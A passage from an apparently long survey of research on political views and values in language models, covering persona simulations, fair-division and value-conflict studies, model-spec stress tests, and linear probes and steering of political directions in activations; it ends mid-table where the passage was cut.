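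These correlations describe differences between ten products, including four pairs that each came from a single developer. With only ten models, unrelated topics will often correlate quite strongly by chance. The models also differed more in how strongly they took a side than in which side they took. On women's rights, for instance, all ten were on the progressive side, with averages from −0.46 to −0.88. A model that tends to choose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" will have more extreme averages on many topics, which could produce correlations without any ideological connection. Kour and colleagues had no human sample for comparison.

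Successive versions of one model would be a more closely related population. Correlations across these versions would show which answers change together as a developer revises the model's training, but the developer might have changed how the model treats two topics for separate reasons.

Personas provide the most variation and allow the most direct comparison with people. The result depends on which personas are in the sample, because a group of strong partisans would show high constraint even if they were all real people. Matching each persona to an actual respondent, as Bang and colleagues did, avoids this problem. The correlations then reflect the model's predictions of how different kinds of people would answer, not how its own default answers are connected, because those amount to only one respondent.

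### Predicting other people's beliefs

A model can predict which beliefs usually go together without holding them, just as a lifelong Democrat can predict that a supporter of gun rights will probably oppose abortion. Ma and Powell tested this ability in GPT-4o, using the 64 statements they had also given to American adults. They told the model how a person had answered one statement and asked it to predict the person's answer to another. They did this for every pair of statements, in both orders, and for each of five possible answers, which took 20,160 prompts.

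The correlations implied by GPT-4o's predictions tracked the human ones well, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two sets. This correlation was still 0.72 for pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning, so the model was not simply matching similar wording.

But GPT-4o's implied correlations were much too extreme. Many were near −1 or 1, well outside the human range. Much of this could come from the method, because each implied correlation was calculated from just five predictions with almost no randomness. Suppose the model predicts 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 as the known answer rises from 1 to 5. The prediction changes by only one point, but the correlation is 0.87. Ma and Powell's results are therefore evidence that GPT-4o knows which beliefs are more closely related, but weaker evidence that it misjudges how closely they are related.

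In a further test, Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o a real person's answers to the eight statements most similar to a target statement. It predicted the person's exact answer to the target 45% of the time, compared with 50% for a statistical model trained on the human data and 29% for chance. Even complete knowledge of the correlations would leave much about an individual unpredictable.

In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) used votes by 5,775 members of a debating website to test nine fairly small models. They gave each model a member's profile, some of the member's earlier positions, or both, and had it predict whether the member agreed with a new statement. The table shows average scores out of 100, with agreement and disagreement weighted equally.

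| Information given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| Profile | 56.0 |
| Earlier positions | 56.5 |
| Both | 57.8 |

In politics, replacing the profile with earlier positions brought little or no improvement. In sports and entertainment, earlier positions helped, but the profile hardly did. Malone and colleagues suggest that political beliefs are more closely tied to social identity than beliefs about sports and entertainment are. But the profiles could include a member's own political label, such as "libertarian", so a model could also do fairly well by predicting what a typical libertarian thinks, without working out how this member's beliefs fit together.

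### Movement on an axis that nobody mentioned

Researchers can change one part of a persona and see what else changes, instead of correlating answers across a population. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a questionnaire of 70 statements. It gives scores from 0 to 100 on economic, diplomatic, government (authority to liberty) and society (tradition to progress) axes.

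A persona aimed at one axis also moved scores on others. For example, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max were slightly less left-wing on economics with the strongest version of an economically left-wing persona than with the second-strongest, but their scores on the society axis kept moving.

In a follow-up experiment that showed this coupling more clearly, Bućan and colleagues wrote four personas that combined left- or right-wing economics with authoritarian or libertarian views of government. No persona included a position on the society axis, but each model's score on that axis varied by 32 to 62 points across personas. On the economic axis, which the personas did address, the range was 50 to 83 points. With the right-wing authoritarian persona, every model scored between 20 and 39 on the society axis, which is the traditional side. With the other three, every model scored above 60, on the progressive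 side.

Asking directly for an unusual combination helped only partly. In a second follow-up, Bućan and colleagues asked seven models to take particular positions. All seven missed the requested position by more when it was left-wing and traditional or right-wing and progressive than when it was left-wing and progressive or right-wing and traditional. The average difference was 6 to 13 points.

The questionnaire may cause some of this correlation. Many of its statements count towards more than one axis, so a persona's answer about economics can also change its score on the social axis. Each persona had only one wording. Without a human comparison, the results don't show whether the models link these positions more closely than people do.

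The experiment resembles Converse's dynamic idea of constraint, in which changing one belief puts pressure on others. But Bućan and colleagues replaced the whole character instead of persuading the same character to change its mind. Without a persona, the models chose "neutral" 38% of the time on average, and Qwen3.6 Max did so 82% of the time. When playing the most radical economic leftist, the models chose "neutral" only 2% of the time. The connections among a persona's committed answers are therefore weak evidence about a default character that often declines to take sides.

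### Stereotypes or coherent values

Simulated respondents may show high constraint because they reason better than the public. A person who reasons carefully from a few principles should have more predictable opinions than someone who has picked up views here and there.

The differences within parties suggest otherwise. Bang and colleagues found that for every model, answers varied less among simulated members of the same party than among real ones. For GPT-6.1-Sol, the spread was only 41% of the human level. Careful reasoning wouldn't obviously have this effect, since two thoughtful Republicans might start from different principles, one from religious duty and the other from property rights, and disagree on many questions. If the model instead gave the typical Republican answer to each question, its simulated Republicans would answer almost identically.

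Suchecki and Florès also found that the models' answers tended towards the typical answer. They used the human data to estimate the average answer for people with each persona's characteristics. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with this average, but at only 0.28 with the actual person's answers. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26. A model may thus describe a group quite well while leaving out most of the differences among its members.

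A stereotype is enough to produce strong correlations among a model's answers. If a model answers questions about guns and climate by predicting what a persona such as a strong Republican would say, its answers will correlate across personas even if it makes no connection between the two issues. Converse thought that many people learn packages of political positions in much this way. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) notes that models can pick up such associations from outsiders' descriptions of a group, and recommends treating a structure that is cleaner than the human one as a failure of the simulation.

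Some of the excess constraint seems to involve a link between a value and a policy, not only a party label. The personas in the European study included how much each person cared about equal treatment and equal opportunities. Suchecki and Florès calculated how much each characteristic contributed to the predictable part of answers about whether governments should reduce income differences. Concern for equality contributed 67% in GPT-5-mini and 48% in Gemini, but only 14% among people, for whom the country they lived in mattered most.

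Many people sincerely believe in equal opportunities and still oppose redistribution, because they think equality means applying the same rules to everyone. The two models seem to have treated a persona's commitment to equality as a strong reason to support redistribution, which would favour one contested meaning of the word over another. The similar wording of the value and the question could also explain the result. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask the models what equality requires.

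## Open-ended tests of how models define and rank contested values

To find out how a model defines a contested value such as equality, a researcher has to let it answer in its own words or give it a decision to make. These open-ended tests can also show how the model ranks two values when it can't satisfy both.

### Rawls and Nozick in a world of shapes

Asghari and Biały (2025), in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, tested whether models could apply two philosophers' rival theories of justice to a setting that neither philosopher had imagined. They drew on Freeden's view of an ideology as a map of concepts, each with a particular meaning and place. A model that has learned how a theory defines and arranges its concepts, and not just some famous sentences, should be able to apply the theory to an unfamiliar case.

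John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone and accept inequalities only if everyone had a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the inequalities did the most good for the worst-off. He called this last condition the difference principle. Robert Nozick started from individual rights. In his theory, a distribution can be just however unequal it is, if people acquired their property justly and transferred it voluntarily, and if society corrects past injustices.

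The prompt described a world of sentient two-dimensional shapes. The fewer angles a shape has, the more easily it can join the Highest Council, and no shape chooses its number of angles. The models had to describe what would make this world just according to Rawls or, in a separate prompt, Nozick. A Google search found nothing relevant that combined either philosopher with geometric shapes, so the models probably couldn't copy an existing answer.

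Asghari and Biały first checked that the models had been trained on the philosophers' writing. They used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, which is 1 if the model predicts every word with certainty. In the four models they could test, a famous passage by Rawls had a perplexity of 2.3 to 4.0 and one by Nozick 3.2 to 13.9. A colleague's unpublished remark, used for comparison, had a perplexity of 140 to 260.

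They then graded the answers like student essays, using a simplified version of Bloom's taxonomy, a list of learning goals that teachers use. The goals were recall (stating the theory's ideas correctly), application (using them in the new world), and reflection (evaluating and justifying one's own answer).

| Model | Recall of Rawls | Application of Rawls | Recall of Nozick | Application of Nozick | Reflection |
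|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemma 2 27B | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| QwQ 32B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Some models attributed concepts to the wrong theory. Qwen 2.5 7B attributed Rawls's difference principle to Nozick, and Llama 3.1 8B made a similar mistake. Llama 3.3 70B attributed a principle of non-discrimination to Nozick, which isn't part of his vocabulary. Gemma 2 27B, by contrast, recalled Nozick's theory poorly but applied it correctly.

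QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did best. It suggested that, under Rawls's theory, triangles and squares might keep their easier access to the Council if the Council's policies improved the lives of pentagons and hexagons. It wrote that it was "a bit stuck" on Nozick because his theory is about property and transactions more than opportunity, but concluded that the system would be just under his theory if nobody had violated a shape's rights in setting it up or running it.

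The answer on Rawls is clever, but a strict reader of Rawls could object to it. Rawls ranks fair opportunity above the difference principle, so benefits for hexagons wouldn't justify a Council that hexagons have little chance of joining. The model used the right concepts but may have ranked them in the wrong order, and the grading scheme had no separate category for this error.

### How much the shapes can show

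All seven models date from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the failures are weak evidence of what a model can do now. The study was also small, with two philosophers and one invented world, and the researchers judged answers against their own understanding of the theories. Some grades are debatable. Llama 3.1 8B received a "yes" for applying Rawls even though it had misread the prompt and proposed giving priority to shapes with fewer angles, which were already privileged. The prompt didn't ask models to reflect, and QwQ writes out its second thoughts by default. Asghari and Biały acknowledge that a conversational style can make an answer seem more thoughtful than a list of bullet points.

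Even perfect answers would show only that a model can reason as Rawls or Nozick would, not that it agrees with either. Asghari and Biały think that a model probably contains many rough and incompatible maps, since it can speak for people who contradict one another. To learn which map the default assistant uses, a researcher would have to leave the philosophers' names out of the prompt.

The assistant might also use the classification in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction* (Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka, 2026), which distinguishes six conceptions of justice in Western thought, including Nozick's and Rawls's. The other four distribute goods according to need, aim for the greatest total well-being, follow a community's own values, or let marginalised groups define and voice their own needs. The six differ on what is owed, to whom, and on what basis.

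Several of these conceptions can lead to the same verdict. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, notes that a model that recommends redistribution might be applying Rawls's difference principle, maximising expected welfare or just repeating the language of progressive policy. He proposes testing models on invented groups, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, with stated incomes, health and opportunities. If the model's decision changes when familiar group names replace the invented ones, it is responding to the names as well as to the facts. Researchers could also describe a historically dominant group as the worst-off and see whether the model protects it, as the difference principle requires.

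Asghari and Biały propose looking inside the network next, with morphological analysis guiding the search. Researchers would try to locate the political concepts that an analyst of an ideology would expect to find, and the connections between them. For Nozick, these concepts might include rights, acquisition and voluntary transfer. Researchers could thus use interpretive theory to decide what to look for before they see the data. The experiment with the shapes shows that the search may be worthwhile, but it examined only the models' answers, so it can't show that these concepts and connections exist inside the models.

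### When a model settles a contested word

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines ambiguity collapse as a model applying a single interpretation to a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the deliberation and argument through which people normally work out its meaning. For example, a model asked which of twenty job applicants is the most qualified might choose one by treating "qualified" as "productive", when the employer would have cared more about leadership. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", which a new law had banned. A yes-or-no answer hides the fact that the Bible is a borderline case.

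Ambiguity collapse resembles decontestation, since both fix one meaning of a disputed concept. Freeden thinks that people couldn't act politically without settling meanings, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose an interpretation to be useful. They are more concerned with how the model settles the meaning. A court or political party settles a word's meaning under its own name, usually gives reasons, and has opponents who can appeal or campaign against it. A model gives its interpretation to a huge number of users, many of whom treat it as final, and there is no comparable procedure for challenging it.

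In an ideology, the meaning of each concept fits the meanings of related concepts, as a person's idea of liberty might fit their idea of property. A model might interpret equality as equal opportunity for one user and as equal outcomes for the next, choosing a definition each time without having a settled conception of equality. A single confident definition is therefore weak evidence of a value orientation. The evidence would be much stronger if the model gave the same definition to different users and across different topics, and if its views on related concepts fitted that definition.

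Research reviewed by Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggests that models interpret some contested words similarly and others differently. Models tend to give a small set of generic descriptions of "democracy" and "free speech". When asked to be "unbiased", they tend to ignore differences between groups, although some conceptions of fairness require considering them. But when several models judged scenarios by the written principles Anthropic uses in training, they often reached different verdicts. A principle about what benefits humanity led to different verdicts in 85% of the scenarios.

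Reasonable people disagree about the same questions, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't think this disagreement is just noise to remove. Complete agreement would worry them more, because it could make one contested reading look like the only possible one. Settling what a term means can also break up a coalition that depends on leaving the meaning open, such as the one that marched behind "Give us back our Sunday".

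### Dividing things fairly

Fairness is easier to test than justice because economists have defined several of its meanings exactly. Suppose Ines and Otto have to divide a clock, a lamp and a rug. Ines values them at 45, 20 and 35, and Otto at 35, 40 and 25. The table, based on an example in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025), shows that each of four reasonable aims leads to a different division.

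| Aim | Ines gets | Otto gets | Value to Ines | Value to Otto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value for both | Rug | Clock | 35 | 35 |
| Nobody prefers the other's share | Clock | Lamp | 45 | 40 |
| The most for whoever has least | Clock | Lamp and rug | 45 | 65 |
| The highest total | Clock and rug | Lamp | 80 | 40 |

The first two divisions leave something unused. The second is envy-free, which means that neither Ines nor Otto would swap shares. In the third, Ines would rather have Otto's lamp and rug, which are worth 55 to her. The division a model proposes as the fairest shows something about how it uses the word "fair", even if it never defines it.

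Hosseini and Khanna gave four models from 2024 ten division problems that an earlier study had given to people, and had each model answer each problem 100 times. People cared most about equality. In one problem, 32.6% of their answers proposed the only division that gave everyone equal value. GPT-4o proposed it once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. The models more often proposed divisions that were envy-free or economically efficient, including very unequal ones.

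Two of the models chose quite differently when they could pick from a menu of four or five divisions. GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still hardly ever chose it. According to the models' explanations, they had worked out their own divisions by giving items one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which seldom produces equality. Even when told to care about equality, GPT-4o found the equal division only about 17% of the time. A model's failure to propose an equal division may therefore reflect its arithmetic more than its idea of fairness.

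Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, avoided much of this difficulty by asking models only to judge a share. They compared the answers of seven models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, with those of 150 people who each answered ten questions. In a typical question, you are one of four pirates dividing a treasure worth $236 to you, and your share is worth $73 to you. A quarter of the treasure would be worth $59, so your share is proportional, but you might still prefer another pirate's share.

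Most of the models were stricter than people, accepting envy-free shares more often and other shares less often. When both sides could gain from a swap, the models made it more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. Some people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

The criterion a model used depended largely on the question. *Fair Like Us?* examined the written reasoning of three models, using another model to label the main criterion in each answer. When given only their own share, the models mostly checked whether it was proportional. When given every share and asked whether theirs was acceptable, they often used proportionality, or envy-freeness if they were also told what the others valued. When asked whether to swap, they mainly considered their own gain. However, they recognised envy-free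 divisions and approved of them as such whatever the question.

The models' use of "fair" wasn't arbitrary, since changing the pirates to siblings or refugees made little consistent difference. But it varied with the decision they had to make, so researchers who ask only one kind of question could easily mistake one of a model's criteria for its whole conception of fairness. The models' written reasoning may also leave out part of what determined their answers. None of the definitions includes need, merit or past injustice, which are the subject of many political arguments about fairness.

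### Schwartz's circle

Research on how models rank values relies heavily on Schwartz's circle of values. Schwartz set out to find values that people in every society would recognise. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), he based his original list of ten on a questionnaire that 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries completed. A later version has 19. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle because he thinks they shade into one another, like colours on a colour wheel.

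Values close together on the circle have compatible goals, and values on opposite sides conflict. Self-direction, stimulation and hedonism form a group called openness to change, which lies opposite security, conformity and tradition. Someone who leaves a secure job to sail around the world, for example, gains novelty and independence but gives up security. Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for the people one is close to) lie opposite power and achievement. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) notes that values influence behaviour but don't directly determine it. Part of their influence comes from directing attention, so a person who cares about others is more likely to notice a chance to help.

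Models' answers partly fit Schwartz's circle of values. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025), a factor called risk-taking correlated at about 0.6 with self-direction and stimulation and at −0.78 with security, as the circle predicts. Another factor, rationality, did not reach a correlation of 0.5 with any of Schwartz's values.

The circle fixes the relations between values more firmly than Freeden's theory does. In Freeden's account, two concepts can support each other in one ideology and conflict in another. Margaret, for instance, thinks that people are free when they can live by their inherited customs. Self-direction isn't quite the same as political liberty, but the circle places it opposite tradition, so a researcher using the circle would expect a conflict where Margaret sees none. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026)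 allows for such cases, since it uses the circle to help software detect values in text but doesn't treat it as a limit on what a text can express.

### Forcing values to conflict

On a questionnaire, a model can rate both security and independence as very important. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) made models choose between such values. They took 12 pairs of opposed values from Schwartz's circle and wrote a public, a professional and a personal scenario for each. One scenario set security against self-direction in a government plan to monitor everyone's data to prevent terrorism. They varied the details and instructions to produce 1,440 questions, which they put to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

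The models also answered the 40-portrait questionnaire that Huang, Qin and colleagues had used. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 6 for how strongly it expressed a given value, and the researchers compared each value's standing in the conflicts with its standing on the questionnaire. The table shows the clearest changes.

| Value | Average change from questionnaire to conflicts | Models that changed in this direction |
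|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a shift from abstract ideals to practical priorities, such as established customs and the welfare of people close by. Oddly, tradition and conformity moved in opposite directions, as did benevolence and universalism, even though the values in each pair are neighbours on the circle. Perhaps the models' priorities don't follow the circle closely. The scenarios also differ from the questionnaire in many ways besides presenting a conflict, so some of the change may come from their particular details.

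A closer comparison would measure what a model says and does in the same scenario, as *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) proposes. For each scenario, the model first says whether it would encourage or discourage each of Schwartz's ten values when advising the user. It then writes the advice twice, once immediately and once after reasoning step by step. If the advice expresses different values from the ones the model said it would encourage, a difference between scenarios can't explain the mismatch.

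The models' priorities also changed easily with their role. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues asked them to argue for one side or the other, for example as a security official or a civil-rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the model argued for it, lower when the model had no role, and lowest when it argued against it. A ranking of values, like a PCT score, therefore describes a persona. Under time pressure and high stakes, the models put more weight on security and achieving goals, and less on pleasure.

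### Hundreds of thousands of dilemmas

Ten values are too few to describe most of the choices that an assistant faces. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) started with 3,307 values that Anthropic researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude. Other models then paired these values at random and wrote user requests in which it was hard to satisfy both values in a pair. In one request, a manager with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. An assistant probably can't do exactly as the manager asks and also give good business advice.

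Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each request, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposed a value to 6 for one that strongly favoured it, and scored the answers. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the models' scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure. Their threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation if six models score 6 and six score 3. Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement.

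Huang, Qin and colleagues, by contrast, found that ten models chose almost the same mix of values when advising people on everyday problems. The two results are compatible because Huang, Qin and colleagues compared averages over many cases, and models can have the same average while disagreeing about individual cases. The larger study's scenarios were also meant to be difficult, and in two-thirds of the original requests the user already leaned strongly towards one value.

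The models disagreed partly along company lines. In the scenarios with high disagreement, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. The pattern was more mixed for social equity and justice. These results count how often a model expressed a value more distinctively than the other models did. A model can express a value distinctively without favoring it in most conflicts, so the counts aren't quite a ranking of the model's values.

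Zhang, Sleight and colleagues mainly wanted to find weaknesses in model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. They had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification. All five failed in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios and in 5.1% of the scenarios on which they disagreed strongly. In the latter, they often failed because the specification's principles conflicted or were open to interpretation.

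The judges also disagreed with each other, sometimes about what a value meant. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model provided one. The judge o3 approved because the course contained nothing false. Another judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, objected that leaving out two well-established theories was a failure of factual accuracy. Both judges valued accuracy, but only Claude 4 Sonnet took it to rule out omitting important truths. Researchers have to decide whether accuracy rules out such omissions before they can say how a model ranks it against respect for a parent's wishes.

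A blog post, *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, used the same data to rank each model's values and found that the rankings predicted behaviour on new questions only some of the time. It also notes that labels such as "legal justice" are hard to interpret. For example, an answer that discussed how to make evidence admissible in court scored only 2 out of 6 for legal justice, but someone who takes legal justice to mean proper procedure might have scored it higher. Rankings may work better for a narrower purpose, since Zhang, Sleight and colleagues report that those from *LitmusValues*, which uses dilemmas about dangerous behaviour such as seeking power, can predict risky behaviour.

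### Values in real conversations

Researchers can avoid invented dilemmas by studying what people ask models in real conversations. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to do more than state facts. To keep the conversations from human readers, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label the values in the answers. The same model had given the answers in about 91% of the sample. They counted anything as a value if it seemed to guide the answer by making some responses better than others. For example, suggesting that an unhappy employee reshape their own job expresses the value of personal agency.

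The most common values were helpfulness, in 23.4% of these conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%, followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Other values depended on the subject. Healthy boundaries came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and historical accuracy in discussions of controversial events. Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted in only 3.0% of the conversations, usually when the request seemed likely to break Anthropic's rules.

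*Values in the Wild* also has some evidence about what Claude means by "autonomy". The label appeared in several forms, including personal autonomy as an individual right, patient autonomy within the limits of medical ethics, and learner autonomy as something a student develops. This is roughly what Freeden would expect, since each neighbouring word gives the concept a different sense. But the variation may mostly reflect the topics that users brought up. Finding out whether Claude has one idea of autonomy or several would require comparing its advice in cases where the different senses lead to different recommendations.

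How often a value appears is also a poor guide to how highly Claude ranks it. People usually come to an assistant for help, so helpfulness appears often whether or not Claude would give it up for another value. Preventing harm is relevant in fewer conversations, but it can override helpfulness in those. The few conversations in which Claude resisted may therefore reveal more about its priorities than the many in which it had no reason to resist.

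### Winning a conflict and being a core concept

A value that outranks every value it conflicts with may still not be a core concept in Freeden's sense, one that the rest of a model's political views depend on. For example, a model might refuse to help anyone build a weapon, whatever their justification. Preventing harm would outrank curiosity, loyalty and profit in these cases, but it would be a limit on what the model does and might explain nothing about its views on inheritance tax or school uniforms.

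A core concept can also rank below another value in a particular case. During an epidemic, a liberal may put health before liberty and support a quarantine. She will probably also want an end date, a right of appeal and some evidence that milder measures have failed. Someone who cares mainly about order may support the same quarantine without asking for any of this. A test that records only the higher-ranked value would give both people the same result. If they can answer freely, whether they attach such conditions shows how much liberty matters to each.

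Forced choices cause a further problem when the values aren't separate. Asked whether liberty or equality should come first, Nora can answer easily, because she thinks laws to make people more equal usually take away some of their liberty. Elias can't, because he doesn't think an assistant who depends on an employer for the rent is free. If forced to choose, he will answer based on his guess about what "liberty" means in the question. A model's answer could depend on a similar guess but would still be recorded as a priority.

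A ranking of values is informative once it is clear what the person ranking them means by each one. Elias and Tomas, for example, understood liberty and welfare in the same way and differed only over which came first. To test a model in the same way, researchers would first ask it what liberty requires in several different cases, then have it choose between liberty in that sense and something else it values.

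## Probes that look for a political direction inside a model

Questionnaires, votes and dilemmas all rely on what a model writes, but if a model is trained to sound balanced, its answers may reveal little about its politics. Some researchers instead examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent a text at each layer. If liberal and conservative texts produce consistently different activations, researchers can train a simple formula, called a probe, to tell them apart.

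### How to train a linear probe

Researchers start with texts that have a known label, such as the party of the politician who wrote each one. They run every text through the model and save an activation, usually the one at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole text. They then look for weights that turn the activation into the label:

ŷ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Here the x's are the numbers in the activation, the θ's are the weights and ŷ is the predicted label. If an activation were just (2, −1, 0.5) and the weights were (0.3, 0.4, −0.2), the prediction would be 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1. The weights also define a direction in activation space, and ŷ measures how far a text's activation lies along it.

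Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit many labels by chance. Ridge regression reduces this risk by choosing the weights that minimise Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣθ². The first term is the squared prediction error, the second penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For a label with two values, researchers usually choose logistic regression, which gives a probability: P(Republican) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in the activation h, and b is a constant.

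Researchers then test the probe on texts that it didn't see in training. A good result could still come from the probe's flexibility, so they compare the probe with a control, such as one trained on shuffled labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who gave each word a random label and subtracted the probe's accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real ones. A bad result shows only that a linear probe can't find the property where the researchers looked, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes.

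Finally, researchers can steer the model along the probe's direction. If the model's text becomes more conservative as they steer more strongly, the direction affects the output.

### Predicting votes from a name

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used this method on the US Congress of 2019–21. They asked a model for a statement by each of 552 politicians, including the president, and began each answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". They saved the activations at that point, before the model had written anything. The label was the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a position from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) estimated from votes.

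They probed the model's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier in the text. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it needed 1,024 probes, one per head. They trained each probe on half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when the rankings are identical.

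| Model | Best single head | Average of the 32 best heads | Same 32 heads on news outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

With shuffled labels, the best heads reached only about 0.15. Non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones, which suggests that linear probes capture most of the information.

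The last column shows the results of a harder test. Kim and colleagues asked the models for statements from 400 news outlets and applied the same probes without retraining them. The predictions matched fairly well with slant ratings from politically balanced panels of analysts, so the probes had learned something more general than a list of politicians' scores.

The correlations for Congress are less impressive than they look, because party alone would produce much of them. In a Congress split evenly between two parties that don't overlap on the scale, a probe that identified everyone's party correctly but ordered the members of each party at random would have a correlation of 0.75. If it gave all members of a party the same score, the correlation would be 0.87. The actual probes distinguish between members of the same party. If they also separated the two parties perfectly, an overall correlation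 of 0.87 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 within each party.

To test whether the direction affects output, Kim and colleagues had the models write 1,134 short essays on nine issues under different amounts of steering. GPT-4o rated the essays from liberal to conservative, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of ten people. With at least 64 heads steered, the correlation between steering strength and rating was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and worst on free speech and trust in science. Much stronger steering made the text incoherent.

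### Republican and Democratic tweets

Votes don't show how politicians talk, so in *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, each labeled with the member's party. At each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tam used the whole activation, a list of 4,096 numbers, rather than the output of single attention heads.

The results are reported as AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen Republican tweet a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first few layers and above 0.92 by layer 14. At layer 18 it was 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets not used in training.

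When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet came from, it was right only 64.4% of the time. Tam concludes that the model contains much more partisan information than its answers show. Part of the difference comes from the measures, because many tweets, such as holiday greetings, have no partisan content. The probe was also trained on a huge number of labelled tweets, while the model answered without examples.

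A simpler way to find a direction than training a probe is to subtract the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one. At layer 18, this gave an AUC of 0.715, meaning it correctly ordered about 14 in 20 pairs of one Democratic and one Republican example, compared with about 19 in 20 for the trained probe. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship has more than one dimension inside the model.

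But a gap of this kind can appear even when party is a single quantity. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is the sum of party and formality, and the second is formality alone. Party is 0.4 for Republicans and -0.4 for Democrats, while formality has the same distribution in both parties, with a standard deviation of 1. The parties' averages differ only in the first number, so the difference of means ignores the second and has an AUC of about 0.71. A trained probe can subtract the second number from the first, which leaves only party and gives an AUC of 1. The gap in Llama might therefore mean that party is mixed with topic and style, not that there are several kinds of partisanship.

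A more direct test is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see how the model's output changes. Tam did this on 150 prompts, with uneven results. The completion about Bernie Sanders became a bland biography. But the model still completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative complaint about "patient care and physician autonomy", and its completion about repealing Obamacare still leaned left.

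Tam offers three explanations. The model's lean might be spread throughout its parameters, partisanship might occupy several directions, or later layers might rebuild what the researcher removed at layer 18. Training a second probe on the activations left after the removal would help to distinguish between these explanations. If that probe could still detect party, there would be more than one direction to remove at that layer.

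### Four axes and the theory behind them

A probe can find only the distinctions that its labels make. DW-NOMINATE scores place politicians on one axis, and party labels sort them into two groups, so a libertarian like Rand Paul and a religious conservative get the same label in Tam's data. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, tried to capture more distinctions by using four axes from the 8 Values quiz.

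| Axis | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
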